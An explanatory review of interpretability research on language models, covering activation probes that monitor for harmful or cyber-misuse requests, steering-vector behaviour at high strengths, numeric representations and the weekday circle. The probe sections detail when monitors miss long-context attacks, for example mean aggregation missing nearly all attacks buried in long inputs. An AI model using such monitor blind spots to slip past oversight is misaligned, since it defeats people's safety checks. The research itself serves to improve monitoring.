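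The false-alarm rates also depend heavily on the threshold. Kramár and colleagues repeated the selection of probes and thresholds, giving missed attacks a fifth of their earlier weight. The exponential average then flagged 4.19% of harmless long inputs and missed 4.76% of long attacks. For the attention probe with a maximum, false alarms fell from 43.97% to 3.82%, while misses rose only to 2.16%. The maximum can therefore work better than the table suggests, but its performance depends on a threshold that is hard to set from short inputs alone.

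### What the failure implies about the direction

The two linear probes are the best evidence about the direction itself. Kramár and colleagues trained both using the mean, then switched one to the exponential average for testing. They chose the best training run and the threshold separately for each probe, so their weights may differ, but neither was trained on long inputs. Using the exponential average instead of the mean reduced the share of missed attacks from 99.13% to 1.73%.

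Some of that improvement comes from flagging more inputs of every kind, but a monitor that flagged 13.55% of inputs at random would miss 86% of attacks. The direction must therefore still separate most of the requests from the surrounding code. The mean's failure is not evidence that Gemini encodes the concept differently in long inputs. In the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found in conversations, by contrast, the readouts at the relevant tokens changed sign.

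Cunningham and colleagues had already found the same pattern in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet models, using linear probes to detect requests about biological weapons. When their probe used the mean, it did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested, which needed about 0.6% of the main model's computation. When it used the exponential average, with no change to training, its performance fell between those of classifiers that needed about 2% and 9%.

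Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) observed the effect word by word in *What are They Thinking?*. They fitted linear probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy to passages of one to three sentences. They applied each probe to 50 stories of 32 sentences, in which only the two sentences linking the paragraphs expressed the concept. In Llama-3-8B, readouts at the latest token, averaged over the stories, rose above the threshold in those two sentences and fell below it afterwards. This pattern disappeared when they applied a probe to the mean of all activations so far, although the mean had given higher accuracy at most layers on the short passages. The results show directly that a direction fitted to short passages can still detect its concept as the text grows, but the stories are much shorter than Gemini's inputs, and the averages may hide errors in individual stories.

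A direction that still responds to the right tokens can also cause false alarms. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on harmless conversations about cybersecurity, and the exponential average flagged 75% of them, while the mean flagged 8%. The direction seems to respond to talk of attacks in general, and a few tokens may be too little context to tell a malicious request from a legitimate one. The harmless long inputs in the table came from ordinary coding requests, so a million tokens of security documentation could cause many more false alarms than the table shows.

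The improved probes provide less evidence about linear directions than the exponential average does. All the attention probes, including the selected one, first pass each activation through a non-linear neural network with two layers of width 100, so their success doesn't show that one direction in the original activation space is enough. The exponential average also has a non-linear step, a maximum over tokens, but it scores each token along a single direction.

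The comparison probably understates how well linear probes can do. On a separate collection of datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for ordinary logistic regression. They attribute the gap to training settings tuned for larger probes. They also give no results for a purely linear probe with ten-token means, so it is unclear how much of the selected probe's advantage comes from the windows and how much from the neural network.

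### Concepts spread through a text

A short window suits a harmful request that is a few lines long in a huge input, but other concepts depend on the whole text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences. The best rules for combining token scores were the mean, an attention-weighted average, and an average weighted by the scores. The maximum and the highest 40-token mean did nearly as well on one set of medical dialogues, but worse overall. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes usually depend on context from every part of the conversation, but may depend on specific words in the medical dialogues.

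*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) used non-linear probes on a model's reasoning to predict whether its final response would be harmful. Across seven models and four kinds of training data, the average AUROC was 0.92 with the maximum across tokens, 0.91 with the mean and only 0.72 with the last token. The estimated probability of harm changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. Averaging removed this noise, but the running mean became less responsive as the reasoning went on. It still predicted the outcome almost as well as the maximum, perhaps because signs of a harmful response appear throughout the reasoning.

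The probe in that experiment turns each activation into a vector of learned features, takes the highest value of each feature so far, and computes a score from those values. The score can therefore fall as the probe reads more tokens, unlike a running maximum of token scores. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) also takes the maximum of each vector entry separately. It found that the maximum worked best for detecting social and governance topics, and the last token for environmental ones. It also warns that the maximum strengthens signals confined to a few tokens but is more sensitive to outliers than the mean.

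With a linear probe, averaging the activations and then scoring the average gives the same result as averaging the token scores, but the order matters when taking a maximum. For example, if the probe has weights (1, −1) and two tokens have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), the tokens score 1 and −1, so the maximum score is 1. Taking the maximum of each entry across the tokens first gives (1, 1), an activation neither token had, which scores 0.

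Newer monitors can learn how to combine information across tokens. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) monitor an agent's long working sessions with a small recurrent network, which updates an internal state at each token. They divide each session into chunks, such as a request or an action, and label each chunk harmful or safe. Training puts the most weight on the highest-scoring tokens in each chunk, so it directly reduces falsely high scores in safe chunks. A token's score depends on both its activation and the network's state, which carries information from earlier text, so a high score doesn't show that the token's activation lies along a particular direction.

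## Reading and steering at the extremes of a concept's range

A probe that detects harmful requests only has to separate two classes, but concepts such as size, date or intensity take a range of values, and a direction that works in the middle of the range may fail near the ends. An extreme activation can be natural, meaning that the model computes it for an input with an extreme value, such as a satellite image of a very strong hurricane. It can also be artificial, meaning that strong steering creates it from an ordinary input, and the model might never produce such an activation on its own.

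### Ordering, spacing and extrapolation

A readout orders values correctly if it always rises with the value. It spaces them evenly if equal steps in the value produce equal steps in the readout. It extrapolates if a formula fitted on one range still holds outside that range. Rank correlation, like AUROC, measures only ordering. Randomly held-out examples come from the same range as the training examples, so they don't test extrapolation.

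Suppose that a concept with value x has the activation (sin 60x°, cos 60x°), which moves 60 degrees round a circle for each unit of x. (Ordered concepts can form such curves because neighbouring values occur in similar contexts.)

| x | Activation | Readout along (1, 0) | Line fitted near zero | Readout along (0.5, −0.87) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | −0.87 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.52 | −0.5 |
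| 1 | (0.87, 0.5) | 0.87 | 1.05 | 0 |
| 1.5 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.57 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0.87, −0.5) | 0.87 | 2.09 | 0.87 |

Near zero, the readout along (1, 0) rises by about 1.05 per unit of x. It keeps the values in order up to x = 1.5, but the steps shrink from 0.5 to 0.13. Beyond that the readout falls, and x = 2 gives the same readout as x = 1. The line fitted near zero predicts a readout of 2.09 at x = 2, but the actual readout is 0.87. Using that line to convert the readout back into a value would give 0.83 instead of 2.

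The problem is in the readout, because the activations still contain x. The direction (0.5, −0.87) orders all five values and spaces them fairly evenly, and a non-linear probe could recover x exactly from the angle. If every value of 1.5 or more instead produced the activation (1, 0), the model would have lost information about x, and no probe could distinguish 1.5 from 2.

### Sizes and dates in language models

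*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) was an early test across a range of values. It recorded Llama-2-13B's activations for 1,000 well-known people or places for each of six properties, such as birth year and population, then looked for the directions that varied most closely with the model's own answers. Seven such directions together explained 91% of the variance in birth year. The figure was lowest for elevation, at 43%.

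They also steered the model along single directions, using the spread of the training activations to set the maximum strength. Without steering, the model correctly answered that the philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902. Steering along one direction moved the answer as early as 1880 and as late as 2012. The answers were almost always in order, but they moved in jumps, with none between 1968 and 2012. As steering along the direction most correlated with birth year grew stronger, the answer fell to 1619, rose to 1888, and ended at 1815. The rank correlation between strength and answer was still 0.91, so a high rank correlation doesn't rule out a reversal at one end.

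When Heinzerling and Inui steered a model's answer for the population of Zittau, a German town, the first step upwards raised it from 40,000 to 10 million. Later steps raised it to 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion, roughly the populations of China and the world. The answers kept nearly the same order as the steps, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but were very unevenly spaced. Heinzerling and Inui concluded that the space is apparently monotonic in this direction but not linear. Some of the unevenness may come from the output, though, because a model trained on many instances of "7.5 billion" may produce that number over a wide range of activations.

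The directions were also not very specific to the properties they targeted. In the 13B model, steering strength had an average rank correlation of 0.85 with the targeted property and 0.58 with the others. Some correlation with other properties is expected, since people born later also tend to die later. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the directions also encode whether a quantity is small or large in general.

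*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) fitted linear probes to the logarithm of numbers written in the text, using models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Mistral-7B, the probe explained more than 99.8% of the variance on artificial questions that mixed ordinary numerals with scientific notation, with a median error of 2.3%. In scientific papers, the median error was 19%. Probes fitted to only one notation transferred poorly to the other. A probe fitted to ordinary numerals explained 56% of the variance for scientific notation, and a probe fitted to scientific notation explained 34% for ordinary numerals.

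Even with the near-perfect probes, comparing the readouts of two numbers that differed by less than about 15% was no better than guessing which was larger. A probe on the last token of the question identified the larger number with 93–99% accuracy across all pairs, so the models did represent the comparison elsewhere. The models answered correctly only 50–70% of the time when asked directly.

Whether number representations count as linear depends partly on which property is tested. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that models keep numbers in order but space larger ones closer together, much as a logarithm does, while other researchers found that linear probes recover values well. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) argues that both are right, because a smooth logarithmic curve is almost straight over a short range. For example, a line through the base-10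 logarithms of 100 and 110 is accurate to within 0.001 at 105, but at 1,000 it gives 5.73 instead of 3. Even within the range where a linear probe works well, another kind of probe may work better. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that probes built from sine waves consistently beat linear regression at reading numbers from the vectors that models store for them.

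### Intense tropical cyclones

The clearest evidence about natural extremes comes from weather images. In *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026) introduced TC-Bench, which contains infrared satellite images of 2,601 tropical cyclones, labelled with the air pressure at the storm's centre. Stronger storms have lower central pressure. The researchers fitted linear probes to predict this pressure from the activations of existing image models, including DINOv3 and CLIP, without training the models further.

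In every model, the probes' errors rose once pressure fell below 980 hectopascals (hPa), roughly where a visible eye becomes common. The training data contained as many storms below this threshold as above it, so the probes didn't have to extrapolate. An ordinary out-of-distribution test would have missed the problem, because the probes worked well on storms recorded by a weather agency left out of training.

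If pressure lay along a curve, as x does in the arc example, a non-linear probe should close most of the gap. Yao and colleagues tried two on DINOv3, their best image model under linear probing. They also tested models trained on video. The table gives average errors, in standard deviations of pressure:

| Model and probe | Moderate storms | Intense storms |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, two-layer network | 0.382 | 0.473 |
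| DINOv3, small transformer | 0.284 | 0.503 |
| VideoMAE, linear | 0.333 | 0.434 |
| V-JEPA2, linear | 0.235 | 0.334 |
| X-CLIP, linear | 0.251 | 0.353 |

Neither non-linear probe removed the gap. The transformer was much better than the two-layer network on moderate storms, but slightly worse on intense ones. The video models did better overall but still had a gap of about 0.1.

The structure of the activations may explain this. The main axis of variation in DINOv3's activations tracked pressure among moderate storms, but mostly tracked visual details such as orientation and texture among intense ones. The activations for intense storms also lay closer together, and their effective dimension was about 60% lower. Yao and colleagues define effective dimension as (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal components. It equals 10 if ten components have equal variance and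 the rest have none, and is close to 1 if a single component accounts for nearly all the variance.

These results point to lost information rather than a badly chosen direction. Storms at 905 and 915 hPa can look nearly identical, and training on general images does little to make a model preserve the difference. Yao and colleagues trained a network from scratch on the pixels, and it predicted the pressure of intense storms with an average error of 0.4, so the images do contain a usable signal.

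The 0.4 is normalised differently from the errors in the table and has no matching figure for moderate storms, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from harder images. Intense storms also span 108 hPa in the dataset and moderate ones only 44, so their errors should be somewhat larger. A more powerful probe might recover more, but a poor linear readout alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because both non-linear probes failed and the spread of the activations shrinks.

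### How the effect of steering depends on its strength

On the same arc, steering to an extreme value gives a different activation from the one the model produces naturally. The line fitted near zero suggests a steering strength of 2.09 to move from x = 0 to x = 2. Steering by that amount along (1, 0) gives (2.09, 1), but the model's own activation for x = 2 is (0.87, −0.5). The steered point is 2.3 units from the origin, whereas every natural activation is 1 unit away. If later layers respond only to the angle, they will treat the steered point as x ≈ 1.07, and no amount of steering in this direction will raise that value above 1.5.

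Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what should happen as steering gets stronger in a simplified language model. Each word in it belongs to one concept, each text contains only one concept, and the model has learned all the word probabilities perfectly. The steering vector is a difference of means. For each word z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after texts about the target concept minus its average after the comparison texts. Steering with strength α multiplies the probability of each word by exp(αM(z)), after which all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1:

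P_α(z) = P₀(z)·exp(αM(z)) / Σ P₀(y)·exp(αM(y)).

Suppose that the target is joy, the comparison texts are gloomy, and only four words are possible:

| Word | M | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ecstatic" | 3 | 1% | 5% | 14% | 43% | 86% |
| "happy" | 2 | 9% | 26% | 47% | 52% | 14% |
| "table" | 0 | 50% | 53% | 35% | 5% | 0% |
| "gloomy" | −2 | 40% | 16% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
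| Both joy words | | 10% | 31% | 61% | 95% | 100% |

A word's probability rises as long as its M is above the average M of all the words, weighted by their current probabilities. Steering raises that average, so the probability of "table" rises a little and then falls, while that of "happy" rises for longer before "ecstatic" overtakes it. The total probability of the joy words only rises, along an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve. Anyone who tracked only "happy" would see a rise and fall and miss the continued rise in the total.

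In this theory, a concept's probability falls steadily as steering increases if all its words have a lower M than every other word, as with "gloomy". If a concept's words include neither the highest nor the lowest M, as with "table", its probability may rise at first but falls to zero under strong steering in either direction. The paper describes this as a return to the unsteered value, but its formula gives zero. Park and colleagues had predicted that the probabilities of concepts other than the one being steered would stay constant. Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to Park and colleagues' stronger assumptions, including perpendicular concept directions.

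Steering also increases the model's average prediction error on ordinary text. For small steering strengths α, the increase is roughly proportional to α² in either direction, so halving α cuts it to about a quarter.

Real transformers also rescale activations to a standard size before using them. When α is very large, αv is much larger than the original activation, so the rescaled sum depends almost entirely on the direction of v. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the model's output then no longer depends on the prompt. Increasing α further doesn't change the output, so the damage to prediction levels off.

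They tested these predictions on 11 language models and 12 concepts. The probabilities of individual words rose and fell as expected. A judge model's ratings of how often the concept appeared in the text mostly followed a sigmoid. In the exceptions, punctuation marks became the most likely next tokens over some range of steering strengths, and the output degenerated before or instead of expressing the concept.

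### Directions that detect a concept but suppress it

The sigmoid assumes that adding a concept's direction promotes the concept. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found directions that suppress the concept when added. They computed each direction as the difference of means at the output of a single attention head, for concepts such as truthfulness, refusal and wealth-seeking. One direction in Qwen 2.5 14B detected wealth-seeking answers with an AUROC of 0.97, yet adding it made the model less likely to choose them. The rank correlation between steering strength and effect was −1.

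They call these inverted steering vectors, and found some for every combination of three models and five concepts. The effect was roughly monotonic over the range of steering strengths that left the output usable, so oversteering can't explain it. Unlike the reversal that Lampinen and colleagues saw after the chakra conversation, it needs no change of context.

Torop and colleagues picked the strongest inverted vectors in each case, which shows that such vectors exist but not how common they are. There is better evidence that they matter from a standard method that steers many of the heads that best detect a concept at once. Reversing the sign for the heads that seemed inverted improved the method's results in 27 of 30 comparisons, by 0.9% to 138%.

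To decide which signs to reverse, Torop and colleagues measured how steering one head changed the readouts at later heads that also detected the concept. Steering along an inverted vector tended to lower those readouts, as if the concept were absent, even before the model had written anything. This measure distinguished inverted vectors from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.91. They present the lowered readouts as a symptom of the inversion, not its cause. One possible cause, which they don't test, is negative feedback. Some heads may respond to a concept by counteracting it, much as sweating is a sign that someone is hot but also cools them down.

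These results limit what we can infer about steering from detection scores. Braun (2025) found in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that Llama-2-7B-Chat could be steered more reliably on behaviours whose positive and negative examples were better separated along the steering direction. He concluded that steering is unreliable where one direction approximates the behaviour poorly. The link between separation and reliable steering may hold on average, but an inverted vector separates the examples very well and still has the wrong effect.

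### Mathematical concepts under strong steering

Steering with mathematical concepts such as "group" and "ring" produces a different kind of reversal, which appears only at large strengths. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, studied two DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each concept's vector was the mean activation over texts about it minus the average over all the concepts. Gangloff had the models continue texts about a specific concept, such as abelian groups, while steering along the vector for a more general one, such as groups. At a strength of 1, the added vector is as long as a typical activation.

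To measure the effect of steering, Gangloff ran the model on its finished text without steering and projected the average activation onto the concept's vector. With steering off, the projection reflects the text the model wrote rather than the added vector, which would have raised it automatically.

| Strength | Effect on the readout | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 0.1 | None | Normal |
| 0.15–0.55 (32B), 0.36–0.55 (7B) | Rises when adding the vector | Increasingly degraded |
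| 1.3 | No longer follows the steering | Incoherent |
| 2 | Below its unsteered value when adding | Incoherent |

Subtracting the vector at strengths of 1.3 and above raised the readout by 28 to 209 standard deviations, although subtraction should lower it. The texts were full of stray punctuation, not more about the concept, and the readouts of all the other concepts rose as well. At a strength of −1.3, the steered concept ranked only 62nd to 68th out of 136 by the size of its readout change. The readout was fitted to ordinary mathematical prose, so it is of very little use on text that is mostly punctuation.

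Even at moderate strengths, steering changed the readout more than the content. On unrelated prompts, inserting one real sentence about the concept raised the readout by 0.15 standard deviations, and a judge model detected the difference. Steering raised the readout by 0.21, but the judge almost always rated the steered text the same as the unsteered text. Natural and artificial increases in a concept can therefore produce similar readouts but very different texts.

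### Comparing the explanations

For the mathematical concepts, the simplest explanation is that strong steering produces activations outside the range that occurred in training. At a strength of 1.3, the added vector is longer than the activation. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) also found that, in Qwen3.6-27B, stronger uniform steering towards honesty or compassion moved the activations further from normal and made the text less coherent and harder to predict. Two more selective methods moved the activations less and largely avoided this decline in the text.

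The kind of nonsense a model produces outside the normal range depends on the vector, however. When Gangloff steered with vectors that still contained a large component shared by all the mathematical concepts, 94% of the words at a strength of 1.3 were connectives such as "therefore", "so" and "then". Random directions did not produce this pattern. The result fits Taimeskhanov and colleagues' proof that the output under very strong steering depends only on the direction.

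Inverted steering vectors reverse the effect at strengths that leave the output usable, so being out of range can't account for them. It also doesn't explain why steering birth years changes other properties. These results suggest that directions overlap with other concepts or that later layers use them in unexpected ways. The vectors for mathematical concepts have a related problem. They were nearly perpendicular to the directions that most increased the probability of the concepts' names, with typical cosines of 0.01 to 0.02, so they would need about 50 to 100 times the strength to raise that probability as much as those directions do. For emotions, the factor was only 11 to 18.

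Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue that the same steering vector works on some inputs but not on others because concepts overlap. They assume that each concept has a fixed direction but drop the assumption that independent concepts are perpendicular, since a space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions. For a given input, the axis of the cylinder is the shift from its current representation to one that expresses the target concept fluently. This shift is a sum of contributions from the target concept and others, and the parts of these contributions that are perpendicular to the axis cancel out.

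Suppose the axis is (2, 0), the sum of (1, 1) from the target concept and (1, −1) from another concept. The steering vectors (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) are both 14 degrees from the axis, but (2, 0.5) is closer to the target's (1, 1), so it should bring out the concept more easily. In a space with more dimensions, a steering vector can deviate from the axis in many directions. Gao and colleagues summarise these as a plane at right angles to the axis, divided into sectors that promote or suppress the concept.

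If the target instead contributes (1, −1) and the other concept (1, 1), the axis is still (2, 0), but the helpful side switches. Someone who knows only the axis can therefore measure how far a steering vector deviates from it, but can't tell whether the deviation will help. Gao and colleagues report evidence for this structure across 100 concepts, several models and several steering methods.

The hypothesis plausibly explains why steering varies from one input to another, but it explains reversals at large strengths much less well. Multiplying a steering vector by α scales its parts along and across the axis by the same factor, so the vector stays in the same sector. Gao and colleagues do say, however, that a larger part across the axis makes the meaning more likely to drift. The hypothesis also has limited practical use because the axis depends on a representation of the desired output,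 which isn't normally available before steering. The cylinder describes how steering vectors deviate around a single input. Concepts themselves still have straight directions, so despite its name, the hypothesis does not place a concept's values around a circle.

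## Multi-dimensional features and the weekday circle

Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0) and each later day another 51.4 degrees round. Projecting the days on the two axes gives these readouts:

| Day | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
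| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The two axes together separate all seven days, but the first axis alone gives the same readout for Tuesday and Sunday, for Wednesday and Saturday, and for Thursday and Friday. Its readout falls until Thursday and rises after Friday. The second axis gives every day a different readout, but it puts Monday between Thursday and Friday. Its closest readouts are only 0.19 apart, while neighbouring days on the circle are 0.87 apart. No other direction in the plane has a larger gap between its closest readouts.

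But a plane can contain two separate concepts. In the plane that Bürger and colleagues found for true and false statements, two yes-or-no concepts each have their own direction. To call the weekday circle a single feature, we need a rule that distinguishes it from such cases.

### Irreducible features

Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if one can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two parts, a and b, that meet either of two conditions. The feature is separable if a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). It is a mixture if a share w of its values lie in a space with fewer dimensions, where b = 0, and the rest lie outside that space:

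p(a, b) = w·p₁(a)δ(b) + (1 − w)·p₂(a, b).

Here δ(b) restricts the first term to b = 0. The feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture. The probabilities cover only the inputs on which the feature is active, such as tokens that name a day.

Their example of a separable feature is the latitude and longitude of places. The two nearly always occur together, but if they are independent, treating them as two one-dimensional features loses nothing. For real places, they are only roughly independent. A town 40 degrees south of the equator, for example, must be in South America, Australia or New Zealand, so knowing its latitude narrows down its longitude considerably.

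Their example of a mixture is dog breeds. Suppose "poodle", "beagle" and "boxer" have the activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The poodle coordinate is 0 for every beagle and boxer, so those two breeds lie in a space with one fewer dimension. Each breed can be a separate feature because no two are active together.

A continuous circle meets neither condition. On a circle of radius 1, if the first coordinate is 0.6, the second must be 0.8 or −0.8, so the coordinates are not independent, and rotating the circle doesn't change this. A straight line can pass through at most two points on the circle, so no share of the values lies in one dimension.

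Seven isolated days are a harder case because the definition, taken literally, makes them a mixture. A line through Thursday and Friday contains those two days and none of the other five. Engels and colleagues didn't expect real activations to meet the conditions exactly, so they also defined two indices that measure how reducible a feature is.

The separability index, S = min I(a; b), is the mutual information between a and b at whichever rotation makes it smallest. Mutual information measures how much knowing one part reveals about the other. If knowing a halves the number of equally likely values of b, it is 1 bit. The mixture index is the largest share of a feature's values that fit in a thin, straight band:

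M = max P(|v·f + c| < ε·√E[(v·f + c)²]).

Here f is the feature's value, v·f + c = 0 is the line along the middle of the band, and the band's half-width is ε times the root-mean-square distance of the values from that line, with ε = 0.1. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

Seven equally common days at the exact corners of a heptagon would have an S of 1.95 bits and an M of 0.29. The weekday feature that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had an S of 0.95 bits and an M of 0.475. Both values were far from this ideal but better than those of typical candidates.

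### Finding circles without choosing the concept

Engels and colleagues found that feature by searching a model's sparse autoencoder, without deciding in advance which concepts to look for. Training penalises the autoencoder for using many dictionary vectors at once. If it had only two vectors for the plane of a circle, it would need both to represent most points. With a large dictionary, it can instead have many vectors spread around the circle, so that only the few nearest to a point are active. When Engels and colleagues trained an autoencoder with ten vectors on artificial points from a circle, the vectors spread out in this way.

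Neighbouring vectors on a circle have high cosine similarity, so the search clusters dictionary vectors by this measure. For each cluster, Engels and colleagues rebuilt the activations from its vectors alone, ignoring tokens that used none of them. They then computed the two indices in planes formed by pairs of consecutive principal components and averaged the results.

"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" sorted about 25,000 dictionary vectors from GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters, about half of which were inspected by eye. Three clusters showed clear circles, for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked how strongly the feature was active and set the circle's radius, so the shape was closer to a cone. Olah's revised definition of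 linearity allows such a shape.

The day cluster ranked 9th out of 1,000 by S × (1 − M), the year cluster 15th and the month cluster 28th, so the indices can pick out features that people had found independently. But eight clusters with no obvious interpretation ranked above the day cluster, and a different way of combining the indices put the month cluster only 105th. The indices can narrow a search, but someone still has to work out what each cluster represents.

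The same search in Mistral 7B, a larger model, produced about 2,700 clusters. Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,000 of them and again found the circles for days and months, but no other obviously irreducible features. The circles also included some related words in sensible places, with tokens for "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

They could not explain why they found so few. They may have failed to recognise some features, others may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may not be many to find. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) supports the view that the search missed some. It used a different kind of autoencoder on Qwen 3.5 and found that much of the structure was one-dimensional, with a long tail of more complicated shapes. But the number of dimensions depended on the method.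 Most learned features needed only a few dimensions with a penalty that favoured sparse solutions, but most needed all the available dimensions without it.

### Changing the day inside a model

A model can have a circle without using it. To test for use, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", covering every starting point and every duration up to a full cycle. The table shows how many answers were correct:

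| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing, on average | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has both the weekday and month circles but did no better than guessing, so the circles alone are not enough for the arithmetic. In the error tables from Engels and colleagues, 13 of Mistral's 18 wrong weekdays and 17 of its 19 wrong months were one step too early. Such errors could come from turning too little around a circle, or from adding ordinary numbers and miscounting.

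They then edited the activations of Mistral and Llama at the token that names the day. They reduced these activations to five principal components and fitted a linear map from the components to a plane, so that each day landed near its assigned point on the unit circle. To change Monday to Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's assigned point and replaced everything outside the plane of the circle with its average over all the prompts. This removed any other trace of Monday from that activation. If the model then answered as if the prompt contained "Thursday", the two coordinates were enough to convey the day.

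In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about Thursday. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt. Intervening on the circle also usually worked better than swapping all five principal components. That comparison was uneven, though, because the swap left the rest of the activation unchanged, and the rest could still encode the original day.

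A second test makes it unlikely that the fitting created the circle, which was a concern because the linear map has five weights for each coordinate and only seven days to place. Engels and colleagues repeated the intervention in Mistral using the plane from the autoencoder search, which they had not fitted to these prompts. They measured the model's score (logit) for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. At layer 8, the average was −2.01 with the autoencoder's plane and −2.58 with the fitted one. When they used the same planes at layer 6 without refitting, the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32, while the fitted one gave 0.03, meaning the model did not prefer the new answer.

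Engels and colleagues also tested whether later layers use both coordinates. In layer 5 of Mistral, they placed the activation at 100 angles and at radii from 0 to 2 in the plane, and recorded the most likely answer at each point. The answer depended mainly on the angle. If later layers used only one projection, the answers would have formed parallel stripes across the plane.

These experiments show that the circle can carry information about the day to the rest of the model and that the model uses both of the circle's dimensions, but they don't rule out other representations of the day. Engels and colleagues replaced the rest of the activation because the model might also store the day there. They also acknowledge that their definition of irreducibility is purely statistical, so a feature could meet it without affecting the model's behaviour.

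### Between Monday and Tuesday

In the original experiments, the activations for the seven days formed tight groups with nothing between them. Engels and colleagues tested whether intermediate times would fall in the gaps by giving Mistral phrases such as "very late on Monday". "Very late" moved the activations slightly towards the next day and "very early" moved them towards the previous one, which suggests that the circle represents time continuously.

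Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) later disputed this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, after repeating the test with 22 clock times on each day, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. The activations shifted in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Nearly all the variation between times of day (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the circle.

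Steering also showed that the model represents the time of day, but not on the weekday circle. Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday's activation along the circle towards a neighbouring day. This barely changed the hour that the model predicted. A shift of the same size outside the circle's plane, along the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one or two hours.

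When Gupta and colleagues moved an activation round the circle at a steady rate in layer 2, the model's output changed little near each day but quickly between days. In 49,678 excerpts of ordinary web text ending in a weekday, the activations formed seven clusters with empty space between them.

This is compatible with *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, in which Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved activations along a curve through the seven days and saw the answers shift smoothly from one day to the next. They steered at layer 28 of 32, where the model is already preparing its output, and Gupta and colleagues also saw smoother changes at that layer. A gradual change in answer probabilities near the output doesn't show that the points between days mean anything in earlier layers.

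The case against a single weekday direction still holds, because seven separate states need two dimensions to form a heptagon. But these results weaken the case for irreducibility, since a continuous circle would fill the gaps between the states and lower the mixture index. Weekdays may be more like dog breeds than the circle suggests, although they share two dimensions and keep their calendar order.

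### Rotation or ordinary addition

A circle makes the arithmetic simple. To find the day three days after Friday, a model could turn Friday's point by three sevenths of a circle, with no extra step for passing the end of the week. Engels and colleagues tentatively suggested that models do something like this, because they found a second circle at the last token of the prompt, where the answer appears. After they subtracted the parts of Mistral's layer-25 activations that depended only on the starting day or only on the duration, the remainder formed a clear circle of answers. Small networks trained only on modular addition are known to use trigonometric methods of this kind.

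*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports a different method in Llama-3.1-8B. When asked which month is six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The addition happens at the last token in layer 18's MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token separately.

The best evidence comes from moving activations between different kinds of prompt. Feucht and colleagues found small subspaces that held the result of each calculation, then transferred the contents of these subspaces from "six months after August" to an unrelated sum. The model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. In more than 60% of cases across all the month prompts, it gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and it never answered with a month. Sums of 9 and 21 produced different answers, although both correspond to September and would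 share a point on a circle of twelve months. The transferred activations must therefore have contained the ordinary sum. Transfers from sums to month prompts also worked, and the result of 6 + 8 made the model answer "February".

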